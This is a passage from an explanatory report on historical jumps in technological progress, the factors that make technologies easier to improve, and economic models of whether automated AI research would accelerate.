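| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 | 67 years until a span came close to doubling it |
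| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | A further thousandfold gain by 1960 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Little further gain in speed |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Fast progress until 1993 |

### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one robust jump of a century or more. That share is too high for technology in general, and at best a loose upper bound, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online for graphs with abrupt turns (AI Impacts, 2019). They had not finished checking about fifty of these when they described their methods.

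Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives four in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

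His list is fairer, but he judged each technology more roughly, mostly from an encyclopaedia entry. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly having a big discontinuity, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. That is close to the one-third he assumed, though eight cases are too few to confirm it.

Even in AI Impacts' skewed sample, large, robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of all progress. The rest came from smaller steps and less certain jumps.

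### Lasting changes in the rate

A lone actor gains much less from one big jump than from a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. She therefore suggests that a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

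The method itself creates part of the overlap between jumps and changes of rate. If a technology begins to improve fourteen times as fast, the first year at the new pace brings as much progress as fourteen years at the old one, which counts as a 13-year jump. Of the 20 trends with jumps, 14 also had a change of rate, but the 20 trends contained 88 jumps, many of which may not have led to any such change.

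In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) draws on the same research and argues that progress often speeds up after a major advance. The table combines some of his examples with others from that research and with cost figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

| Technology | Earlier pace | Faster pace | How long the faster pace lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
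| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 1964–1965 |
| Cost of reading a human genome | Halved every 20 months | Halved every 5 months | 2007–2011 |
| Superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure | 0.41 kelvin a year | 14 kelvin a year | 1986–1993 |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 1956–1965 |
| Brightest artificial light | Doubled every 10 years | Doubled every 6 months | More than 15 years after 1960 |
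| Telecommunications (capacity × distance) | Doubled every 6 years | Doubled every 2 years | Decades |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years | About three centuries |

A faster pace of improvement can be brief, as it was for land and air speed records. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* dates the speedup on land to just after the first jet-propelled vehicle. Drivers reached about 600 mph in 1965, then took until 1997 to raise the record to 763 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* dates the speedup in the air to the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet. The record reached 2,070 mph by 1965, but then rose more slowly than it had before the Fairey Delta 2, to only 2,193 mph by 1976.

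Superconductors are materials that carry electricity with no resistance when cold enough. The first, discovered in 1911, worked at 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). By early 1986 the record was still below 30 kelvin, and the leading theory seemed to rule out anything higher. That year researchers unexpectedly found a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. In 1987 a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1993 the record was 133 kelvin.

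According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1986 and 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. But the 5.7 figure is an average up to 2015, and the last material in the series superconducts only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the 1993 record stood until *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reported 151 kelvin. The team squeezed a crystal of the 1993 material at very low temperature and released the pressure suddenly, which preserved some of the temperature gain that the pressure had produced. The ordinary-pressure record has therefore risen by about 0.55 kelvin a year since 1993, hardly faster than before 1986.

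Superconductors under high pressure have kept improving quickly. Their record temperature rose from 164 kelvin in 1994 to 298 kelvin, or 25°C, in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an average of more than 4 kelvin a year for three decades. But the new material needs about 2.6 million times the pressure of the atmosphere, so nobody can make a power line from it. Superconductors have had a lasting change of pace if one counts materials that exist only inside a tiny laboratory press, and otherwise only a seven-year burst.

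Book production is the longest-lasting case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses historians' estimates of how many books Western Europe produced in each century or half-century. At the faster pace of one doubling every 43 years, output grows more than a hundredfold in 300 years, compared with about sevenfold at the old pace. The figures for handwritten books are weak because historians extrapolated them from surviving copies.

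Before Johannes Gutenberg's press of about 1439, book production mostly followed the growth of monasteries, universities and towns. Afterwards, a feedback loop drove it. Cheaper books made learning to read more worthwhile, and more readers meant larger print runs, which made each copy cheaper still. This may be why printing kept up its faster pace for so long, unlike the speed records.

Since 2001, the genome institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Reading a human genome cost them about $95 million that year and $7 million in October 2007. The centres then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and by October 2011 the cost was under $8,000, roughly a 900-fold fall in four years. The next 15-fold fall, to about $500 in 2022, took more than a decade, a slower decline than before 2007.

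A technology can also improve faster without any jump. Optical fibre cut the doubling time in telecommunications to a third, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more. Korzekwa notes that computer chips are a clear counterexample to his own pattern, because their cost and performance improved at a remarkably steady pace through several changes in the underlying technology. He puts the chance that at least one of the four patterns in his article is mostly wrong at about 50%.

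He attributes the bursts to the many easy improvements that a first version leaves undone. Once a device exists, engineers can see what is wrong with it, and each fix takes little work compared with the original invention. If he is right, progress should slow once the easy fixes run out, as it did in aircraft and sequencing. Theories of technological improvement try to explain why some technologies run out sooner than others.

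### Nuclear weapons

The first atomic bomb is probably the best-known example of a sudden advance. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised this figure from around 0.5 to 2, or two doublings. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 raised it to about 4,500, another eleven doublings. At the old pace, that would have taken well over 5,000 years. AI Impacts' more exact calculation gives about 7,000 years, and other reasonable ways to draw the old trend still give more than 3,000.

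The jump was so large because nuclear bombs use a different source of energy. Conventional explosives release energy by rearranging atoms into new molecules, while a nuclear bomb splits the atoms' nuclei, which hold far more energy. No explosive lies between the two, so people could not have reached the bomb by gradually improving conventional explosives.

The timing of the discovery also contributed to the sudden jump. A few years before 1945, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. The United States began to build them almost as soon as its leaders learned they were feasible, and spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that bombs were already worth building by the time anyone discovered how. If scientists had understood fission decades earlier,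 when the project was still too expensive, other people might have expected the bomb.

The first bombs were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946: cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946: including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

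These figures are rough. The cost of one more bomb comes from an officer's remark that it was about $25 million at the time. The conventional prices cover only the explosive, not the casing or the rest of the weapon, so they make ordinary bombs look too cheap. Some of the weapons in the last row may be refurbished old ones. Still, nothing in the evidence suggests that explosive power suddenly became thousands of times cheaper in 1945, though it did become thousands of times lighter.

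The atomic bomb let one aircraft destroy a city. This depended much more on the bomb's weight than its price, so a steady trend in cost would not have made Hiroshima any safer. Someone who wants to show that progress was smooth can usually find a measure that was, so the measure has to fit the question. Cost matters most in a contest between economies, but weight may matter more in a war.

The bomb also came closer than any other case to giving one actor exclusive use of a huge advance. The first version of a technology usually works poorly, but the Manhattan Project needed a working weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials, so its engineers solved the practical problems before the first test. The American monopoly still lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, built with help from spies inside the American project.

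The United States could do little with its lead in the meantime. About 90% of the project's cost had gone into building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and the supply of these materials limited how fast the country could make bombs. By the end of its 1946 tests, it had built nine bombs and had four left. The monopoly also did not speed up American economic growth, because bombs produce nothing and could have helped their owner only through conquest or threats.

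### Crossing the Atlantic

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a large jump in crossing speed, but it didn't result from anyone's sudden progress. Steamships had been getting faster for decades, cutting the crossing from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours in a converted bomber. Their average speed of 106 knots was about four times that of the fastest liner, and AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of the trend.

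The Atlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes could finally fly far enough to cross, not because they had suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 mph, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet at a time. Planes improved in both speed and range over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed affected the record only when range reached about 1,600 miles, and then they all took effect at once.

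Grace thinks the intercontinental missile followed the same course. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The fastest crossings by plane had averaged only a few hundred knots, so the first missile able to cross was bound to break the record by an enormous margin. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump years in advance.

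Hanson's exception for brain emulation is similar, since a nearly complete emulation would be worth almost nothing. The Atlantic flight suggests that such a threshold doesn't necessarily favour one secretive project. Several teams were competing for a newspaper's cash prize, and Alcock and Brown were the first to succeed. Their plane crash-landed in a bog, and regular aeroplane passenger flights across the North Atlantic began only in 1939.

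The flight did mark the start of a faster trend. By Korzekwa's figures, crossing speeds doubled over about 300 years under sail and in about 50 years under steam, then doubled twice in less than 40 years by air. An American spy plane set the record of 1,569 knots in 1974, and it still stands. Today's airliners are slower than Concorde was in 1973 because airlines and passengers care more about fares than speed.

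### The pyramids

Egypt's pyramids brought a burst of growth in building height that later ended completely. The tallest structures had taken about 7,000 years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Then, around 2650 BCE, the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres high. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the pyramid about 9,000 years ahead of the trend. *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara* (Mark, 2016) traces the beginning of Egyptian pyramids to one monument, one king and one architect.

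Four more pyramids broke the height record in about a century, the last of them at 146.5 metres. During that century, the record doubled roughly every 80 years, compared with about every 5,000 years before. Nobody then built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, or more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. If the faster trend had continued after 2550 BCE, it would have led to a kilometre-high pyramid within about 230 years.

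Korzekwa attributes many records for height and size to people who had the money and desire to build, using existing methods and materials. If that is true of the pyramids, the jump in height came from a king's decision to spend far more on it than anyone had before. Spending more could not have kept raising the record this fast for long. A pyramid twice as high with the same shape needs eight times as much stone, and building pyramids did not increase the number of workers or what each could produce, so each further doubling would have needed a much larger share of Egypt's workers.

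### Where jumps were common and where they were rare

Most of the jumps in AI Impacts' study were in single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Jumps were much rarer in measures of how well a product did its main job.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps per trend | Jumps of a century or more per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
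| One technical feature, such as superconducting temperature | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A product's performance at its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

One possible reason is competition. When many people care about a measure, they look hard for improvements and usually find plenty of small ones, which leaves few large gains to find by chance. The Atlantic record fits this explanation. From 1841 to 1909, shipping lines competed openly for the fastest crossing, and their progress came in small steps. The largest jumps after that came when record speeds were less of a goal.

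A technology can also improve suddenly in one respect because its builders sacrifice others. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in 1918, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. A measure that included accuracy and cost would have shown a much smaller advance, or none.

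Several famous inventions made little difference to broader measures. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling quickly before penicillin came into wide use, partly because an earlier drug worked well, though it was terrible to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of earlier machines in how much cotton each worker could clean, but American cotton production grew just as fast before it as after.

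This pattern supports Hanson, because an actor would need a jump in overall economic value to outgrow the world, and jumps seem to be rarest there. But the evidence is thin, because only six trends measured a product's main performance, and the few that measured value had poor data. For example, AI Impacts could not tell whether book prices fell in a jump after the printing press, because it had only 32 price quotes from before 1450. Some trends may look smooth only because the records are too sparse to show a jump.

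### Did the owners pull ahead?

None of these studies measured whether a jump led to lasting faster growth for its owner, but the histories of the cases suggest it rarely did. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The recipe for the 1987 superconductor was public, and laboratories around the world repeated the result within weeks.

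Gutenberg lost his press to a creditor in the 1450s, just before printing spread. By 1500, printers worked in more than 200 European towns. Book production grew faster for three centuries because so many people had presses, and no single printer could have created the growing market of readers.

The best example of a company keeping its advantage comes from DNA sequencing. Several firms were selling the new machines by 2007, and Illumina came to dominate the market. Its revenue rose from about $370 million in 2007 to just over $1 billion in 2011, doubling every two to three years, while the world economy took decades to double. Over the same four years the cost of reading a genome fell about 900-fold, so most of the benefit went to the laboratories that bought the machines. Illumina's revenue reached about $4.5 billion in 2021 and has grown little since. Its machines read DNA far better than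 earlier ones, but they gave the company no similar advantage in any other industry.

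## What makes one technology easier to improve than another?

Some technologies improve about a hundred times as fast as others, and the difference can last for decades. If engineers and economists could explain why, they might recognise a technology that is easier to improve before anyone pursued it.

### How fast technologies improve

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted 97% of the US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 fields and estimated how fast each field was improving. The average estimate was 19% a year, raised by a few very fast fields. More than 60% of fields improved by less than 12.5% a year, and nearly 83% by less than 25%.

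| Field | Estimated improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment (slowest) | 1.9% | 37 years |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14% | 5 years |
| Semiconductor devices | 43% | 20 months |
| Databases for online commerce | 178% | 5 months |
| Managing computer networks (fastest) | 229% | Under 4 months |

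All of the twenty fastest fields involve software. The slowest twenty are mostly simple objects such as handles, candles and clothes hangers.

Researchers have long-run performance data for only about 30 technologies, so Singh and colleagues used patent citations to estimate how fast the others improve. A patent is "central" if it lies on many of the citation chains connecting earlier inventions to later ones. Among the 30 measured technologies, those whose patents were more central improved faster, with a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate. On a scale where the average patent scores 0.5, each extra 0.1 of centrality multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9.

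The fastest rates are the least certain, because hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods. These rates also changed between versions of the study. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which covers the published version, gives a top rate of 216%, for a different kind of software. The broad ranking is more believable than any single figure.

The amount of research in a field, measured by its number of patents, explains only about 2% of the variation in how fast technologies improve. Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies with central patents improve quickly because they benefit from advances made elsewhere. If so, fast-improving technologies are poorly suited to secret development, since much of their progress comes from outsiders.

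A high improvement rate also doesn't imply fast growth in output. At 229% a year, performance doubles ten times in about three years. An actor whose output grew that fast could go from 0.1% of the world economy to matching everyone else combined. No maker of network software has grown like this, because such software does only one kind of job and customers don't pay twice as much when it gets twice as good.

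### Parts that depend on one another

A bicycle maker can fit better brakes without changing the pedals, but a heavier aircraft engine affects the wings, the balance and the fuel tanks. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how much such links between parts slow progress. In the model, an inventor picks one part of a design at random and tries a new version of it, which also changes the costs of the parts linked to it. The inventor keeps the change only if it lowers the combined cost of the part and those linked to it.

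Suppose that a new version of any part is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to a dollar, and that every part's cost has already fallen to 10 cents. If changing a part affects nothing else, one attempt in ten lowers the cost. If each change affects three parts, the three new costs must add up to less than 30 cents, which happens about once in 220 attempts. If each change affects ten parts, the chance is about one in 3.6 million.

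Links also make the odds worsen faster as costs fall. By the time each part costs 5 cents, success is half as likely as before in the design without links, an eighth as likely with groups of three, and about a thousandth as likely with groups of ten. In the long run, the cost of the whole technology is proportional to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(*γ* × *d*))

where *d* is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself, and *γ* is how hard it is to improve a single part. In the example, *γ* is 1.

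| Parts affected by each change | Cost after attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost after 1,024 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 0.1% |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many | 10% |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many | 50% |

The total number of parts doesn't affect this long-run rate. A machine with thousands of parts can improve as quickly as one with ten if each change affects the same small number of parts in both.

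A design with fewer links could be an easier route in Hanson's sense. Suppose a small project finds a design in which each part can change alone, while everyone else uses one in which each change affects three parts. Both start at the same cost, and the rest of the world makes 1,000 times as many attempts. After 32 attempts, the project has cut its cost to 1/32 of the starting level, and the others have reached about the same cost after 32,000. The project then moves ahead, and its lead grows until the others copy the design.

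In real products, some parts are linked to more of the other parts, and the part that is hardest to improve eventually limits how fast the whole product improves. If there is only one such part, costs barely change for long periods, then drop sharply when someone improves it. If many parts are equally hard to improve, their gains average out and progress is steady. This could explain why some technologies advance in jumps while others follow a smooth trend.

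The model leaves out much of what engineers do. Inventors in the model guess at random, never learn from earlier attempts, and cannot redesign a product to remove links between parts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that this model and similar ones ignore the exchange of ideas between science and technology. A typical product's cost falls by about 20% each time total production doubles, which matches the row for three parts. This is weak support for the model, because nobody has measured *γ* separately and other combinations of *γ* and *d* would fit equally well. McNerney and colleagues proposed a better test, comparing engineers' diagrams of real designs with the products' cost records.

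### One slow step

A slow step in improving a technology can limit progress as much as a slow part in its design. Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop each new version of a device, 50 for design and 50 for testing. If design became instant, testing would still take 50 days, so the company would work only twice as fast. If design had taken 90 of the 100 days, only ten days of testing would remain, and the company would work ten times as fast.

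In general, if a share *p* of the time disappears, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. To develop new versions 1,000 times as fast, the company would have to eliminate 99.9% of the original 100 days, leaving 2.4 hours. The gain is smaller if the faster steps still take some time. If 90 days of design shrink to nine, the job takes 19 days and goes only about five times as fast.

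A company can sometimes get around a slow step by running many tests at once, which helps if later tests don't depend on the results of earlier ones, or by replacing some tests with calculations. Both are easier in some fields than in others. Software may improve so quickly partly because a programmer can often test a change within minutes, while a plant breeder has to wait for a crop to grow.

### How quickly progress gets harder

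Even without a slow step, a technology may need more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured this by dividing each field's rate of improvement by the number of researchers its budget could pay for.

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is growth of roughly 35% a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Other ways of counting the industry's research give an increase of 8 to 26 times.

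Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5% a year from 1960. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better seeds grew sixfold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans, but yields didn't rise any faster. US regulators approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate from 1970 to 2014, while research effort grew ninefold. The years of life saved per published clinical trial on cancer fell by more than 80% between 1985 and 2006.

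Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort across the whole American economy must double every 13 years just to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

Chips were the easiest field in the study to improve, measured by how many more researchers a field needs after each doubling of performance. This is a fairer comparison than the total increase in researchers, because chips needed 18 times as many researchers over a period in which their performance doubled more than twenty times, while crop yields doubled about once. If research productivity is inversely proportional to performance raised to the power *β*, the number of researchers must grow by a factor of 2^*β* with each doubling to keep the same pace. The table applies this to Bloom and colleagues' estimates, including research on crop protection as well as seeds.

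| Field | *β* | Researchers needed after performance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 11 times as many |
| Wheat | 3.7 | 13 times as many |
| Soybeans | 3.8 | 14 times as many |
| Corn | 4.5 | 23 times as many |

Cotton was an exception. With crop protection included, its research became more productive over the period.

*β* plays the same role here as *γ* × *d* in the design model, so the two pieces of research can be compared. The estimate for the whole economy, 3.4, is close to the value of 3 that matches typical cost records. Because *d* cannot be less than 1, the model could produce the very low estimate for chips only if single parts were extremely easy to improve. More likely, chipmakers knew that smaller transistors would be better and had to work out how to make them, rather than guessing at random.

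### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Researchers may have turned to goals that these measures miss, such as crops that survive drought. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, calculates that corn research could be as productive as ever only if the share of it aimed at yields had fallen by 83–95%, which he finds hard to believe. He also cites similar declines in research productivity among German and Chinese firms, although some industries and periods show none.

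*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a stronger challenge, using patents as a direct measure of ideas. For American firms as a whole, patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, but those companies hold a shrinking share of patents. Firms whose patents grew faster continued to have faster growth in sales per worker, but the growth that patents could not explain declined. Fort and colleagues therefore suspect that something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing the economy.

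*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that research in American manufacturing has become more effective at raising productivity, but that rivals' new ideas now make each innovation obsolete sooner. If so, a firm may now be able to get ahead more easily but have more trouble keeping its lead.

These findings weaken the conclusion about the whole economy more than the conclusions about chips or crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured performance directly. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. The dispute affects how much new researchers could achieve. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding researchers, including artificial ones, should speed up growth. If the obstacle lies elsewhere, many more researchers might achieve little.

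Even by Fort and colleagues' figures, a firm's ideas grow more slowly than its research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research budget typically got about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 39% more. A small project is therefore unlikely to outgrow its rivals just by reinvesting its profits in the same kind of research.

### Many small pieces or a few large ones

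Hanson thinks most innovation consists of many small improvements, so no single discovery is likely to make a field much easier for one group. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the most cited academic papers receive only a small part of all citations, and that this pattern is much the same in every field. He also cited the record of the best locomotive in use at each date since about 1800, in which, as he remembered it, the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. He added that a big idea takes effect gradually because it depends on small ones.

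Neither piece of evidence is very strong. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and scientists often stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted. Hanson described the locomotive record from memory and gave no figures.

The earlier figures for steam engines' coal use allow a rough check. Watt's engine accounts for about a third of the proportional saving between Newcomen's engines and those of the early twentieth century, so one person's design contributed a great deal, but most of the improvement came from others. Hanson said he would reconsider if he saw cases in which one large innovation greatly improved a whole system.

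His argument works best for fields that many people have already searched, since the first people to explore a less-searched field may still find large, easy gains. A field can also get easier for a while, as cancer research did between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before its productivity declined.

But a small field is not necessarily easy to improve. Eight of the twenty fastest fields in Singh and colleagues' study have fewer than 500 patents, but so do eighteen of the twenty slowest. It is also hard to say what counts as a field. When the Wright brothers began work, few people were trying to build aeroplanes, but many were working on flight, mostly with balloons and airships. After any breakthrough, one can define the field narrowly enough that hardly anyone was working in it, so the idea helps with prediction only if someone defines the field beforehand.

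A new physical principle can also make large gains possible, as nuclear fission did for explosives. People can sometimes see that such gains are possible long before they know how to get them. Physicists knew about the energy inside atoms early in the twentieth century but found no practical way to release it until the late 1930s.

Even an approach that will eventually be much better usually starts out worse than the one it will replace, which gives rivals time to notice it and invest. They may have less time in software, because existing computers and operating systems already handle many of the details that would otherwise slow down a new idea.

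### Signs of an easier route

| Feature | What to look for in advance |
|---|---|
| Few links between parts | Engineers can change one part without redesigning the others |
| No slow step | Each trial is quick from start to finish, with no long wait for construction or testing |
| Difficulty that rises slowly | Each doubling of performance needs only slightly more researchers than the last |
| Plenty of room to improve | The best existing product is far from any known physical limit |
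| Few people searching | Most rivals doubt that the approach can work, or lack something they need to try it |
| Many uses | Improvements lower costs in many industries, including the one that makes the technology |
| Hard to copy | Rivals cannot learn the method from the product or from departing staff |

Computer chips in 1971 had at least three of these features: they became harder to improve only slowly, they had plenty of room to improve, and they turned out to be useful almost everywhere. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research that year, according to Bloom and colleagues. By 2014 its research on chips had grown about 350-fold, compared with eightfold for the whole industry counted in the same way. Intel's share of the industry's research thus doubled more than five times in 43 years. But dozens of other companies were also improving chips and the equipment to make them, and Intel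 remained a tiny part of the world economy.

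## When does a system that helps improve itself keep speeding up?

Engineers use computers to design better computers, and many other technologies have a similar feedback loop, but such a loop does not guarantee that progress will speed up. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, illustrates this with an economy that has 200 units of inputs, such as labour and machinery. The economy produces 20 units of output and turns a tenth of that into new inputs, so it adds 2 units and grows by 1%. Once it has 400 units of inputs, it must add 4 to grow by 1% again. If output has also doubled, to 40, it adds exactly 4 and growth stays at 1%. If output has quadrupled, to 80, growth rises to 2%. But if output has risen only to 30, growth falls to 0.75%, even though the loop is still running and the economy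 is still getting bigger.

### Three kinds of feedback

Theorists often describe such loops with one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the level of a technology, and d*A*/d*t* is its rate of gain per year. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* sets how strongly the level affects that rate. When *A* doubles, the rate becomes 2^*r* times as large. Roodman fitted the same equation to world output but wrote it in terms of the percentage growth rate, so his *B* of 0.55 corresponds to an *r* of 1.55.

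Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 1.41 times as long | Equally long | 0.71 times as long |
| Fifth doubling | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 23 years | 1 year | 16 days |
| First ten doublings together | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
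| Endless doublings | Forever | Forever | 3.4 years |

With *r* at 0.5, the technology keeps improving, but progress becomes very slow. With *r* at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.4 times as long as the first one. Doubling *k* halves all the times in the table but doesn't move a technology from one column to another. More money or talent can therefore make progress much faster without making it accelerate.

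### Researchers, duplication and harder ideas

To find out what determines *r*, many recent models of AI progress start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive they are. λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time the technology doubles, the same researchers' percentage rate of progress falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is above zero, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

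The outcome can be different if the technology itself supplies the researchers. Suppose AI does all of the research, and *A* is its efficiency, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows, this adds λ to the exponent of *A*. If computing power is fixed, then

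*r* = 1 + λ − β

and growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers speed up progress by a factor of 1.74, harder ideas slow it by a factor of 1.41, and the growth rate ends up 23% higher. With the two values swapped, it ends up 19% lower.

Each time the system's performance doubles, it has twice as many researchers, so progress speeds up if it needs less than twice as many to keep its old pace. Bloom and colleagues estimate that computer chips need only 1.15 times as many researchers after performance doubles, while the whole US economy needs 11 times as many. A chip industry whose own chips did all its research would easily pass this test, though it would have to wait for factories to build each new generation. In the whole economy, doubling the number of researchers each time productivity doubled would fall far short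 of keeping the old pace.

### What the formula leaves out

Ord points out that this calculation describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, not in intelligence. AI systems could also become cleverer as they become more numerous, so the calculation may understate how fast a self-improvement loop could go. Some economists think it overstates the speed, because it assumes that more research labour can make up for a shortage of almost anything else.

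In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard formula implies enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. For growth to keep speeding up, AI must both get more efficient at the tasks it already does and learn to do more of the rest, and it must do both fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more and more work. When Tadepalli put rough data on AI research into the model, growth accelerated without end in 49% of simulations.

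Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions whether λ can stay constant. A constant λ would let a large enough team make progress as fast as it liked, even with today's tools. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test a series of changes, each building on the last. Trammell concludes that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, and that better tools for dividing up and coordinating work raise that limit.

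The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises as fast as the number of artificial researchers, Jones's equation still gives the right answer. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

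A loop may also have several links, and one weak link weakens the whole loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1.2%. The product of the two is 0.6. If β is 0.7, existing technology adds another 0.3 directly, so *r* is 0.9 and progress slows down. If the first link strengthened from 0.5 to 0.7, *r* would rise to 1.14 and progress would speed up. A shortage of data or computing power could later weaken a link again and end the acceleration.

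### How long one trip round the loop takes

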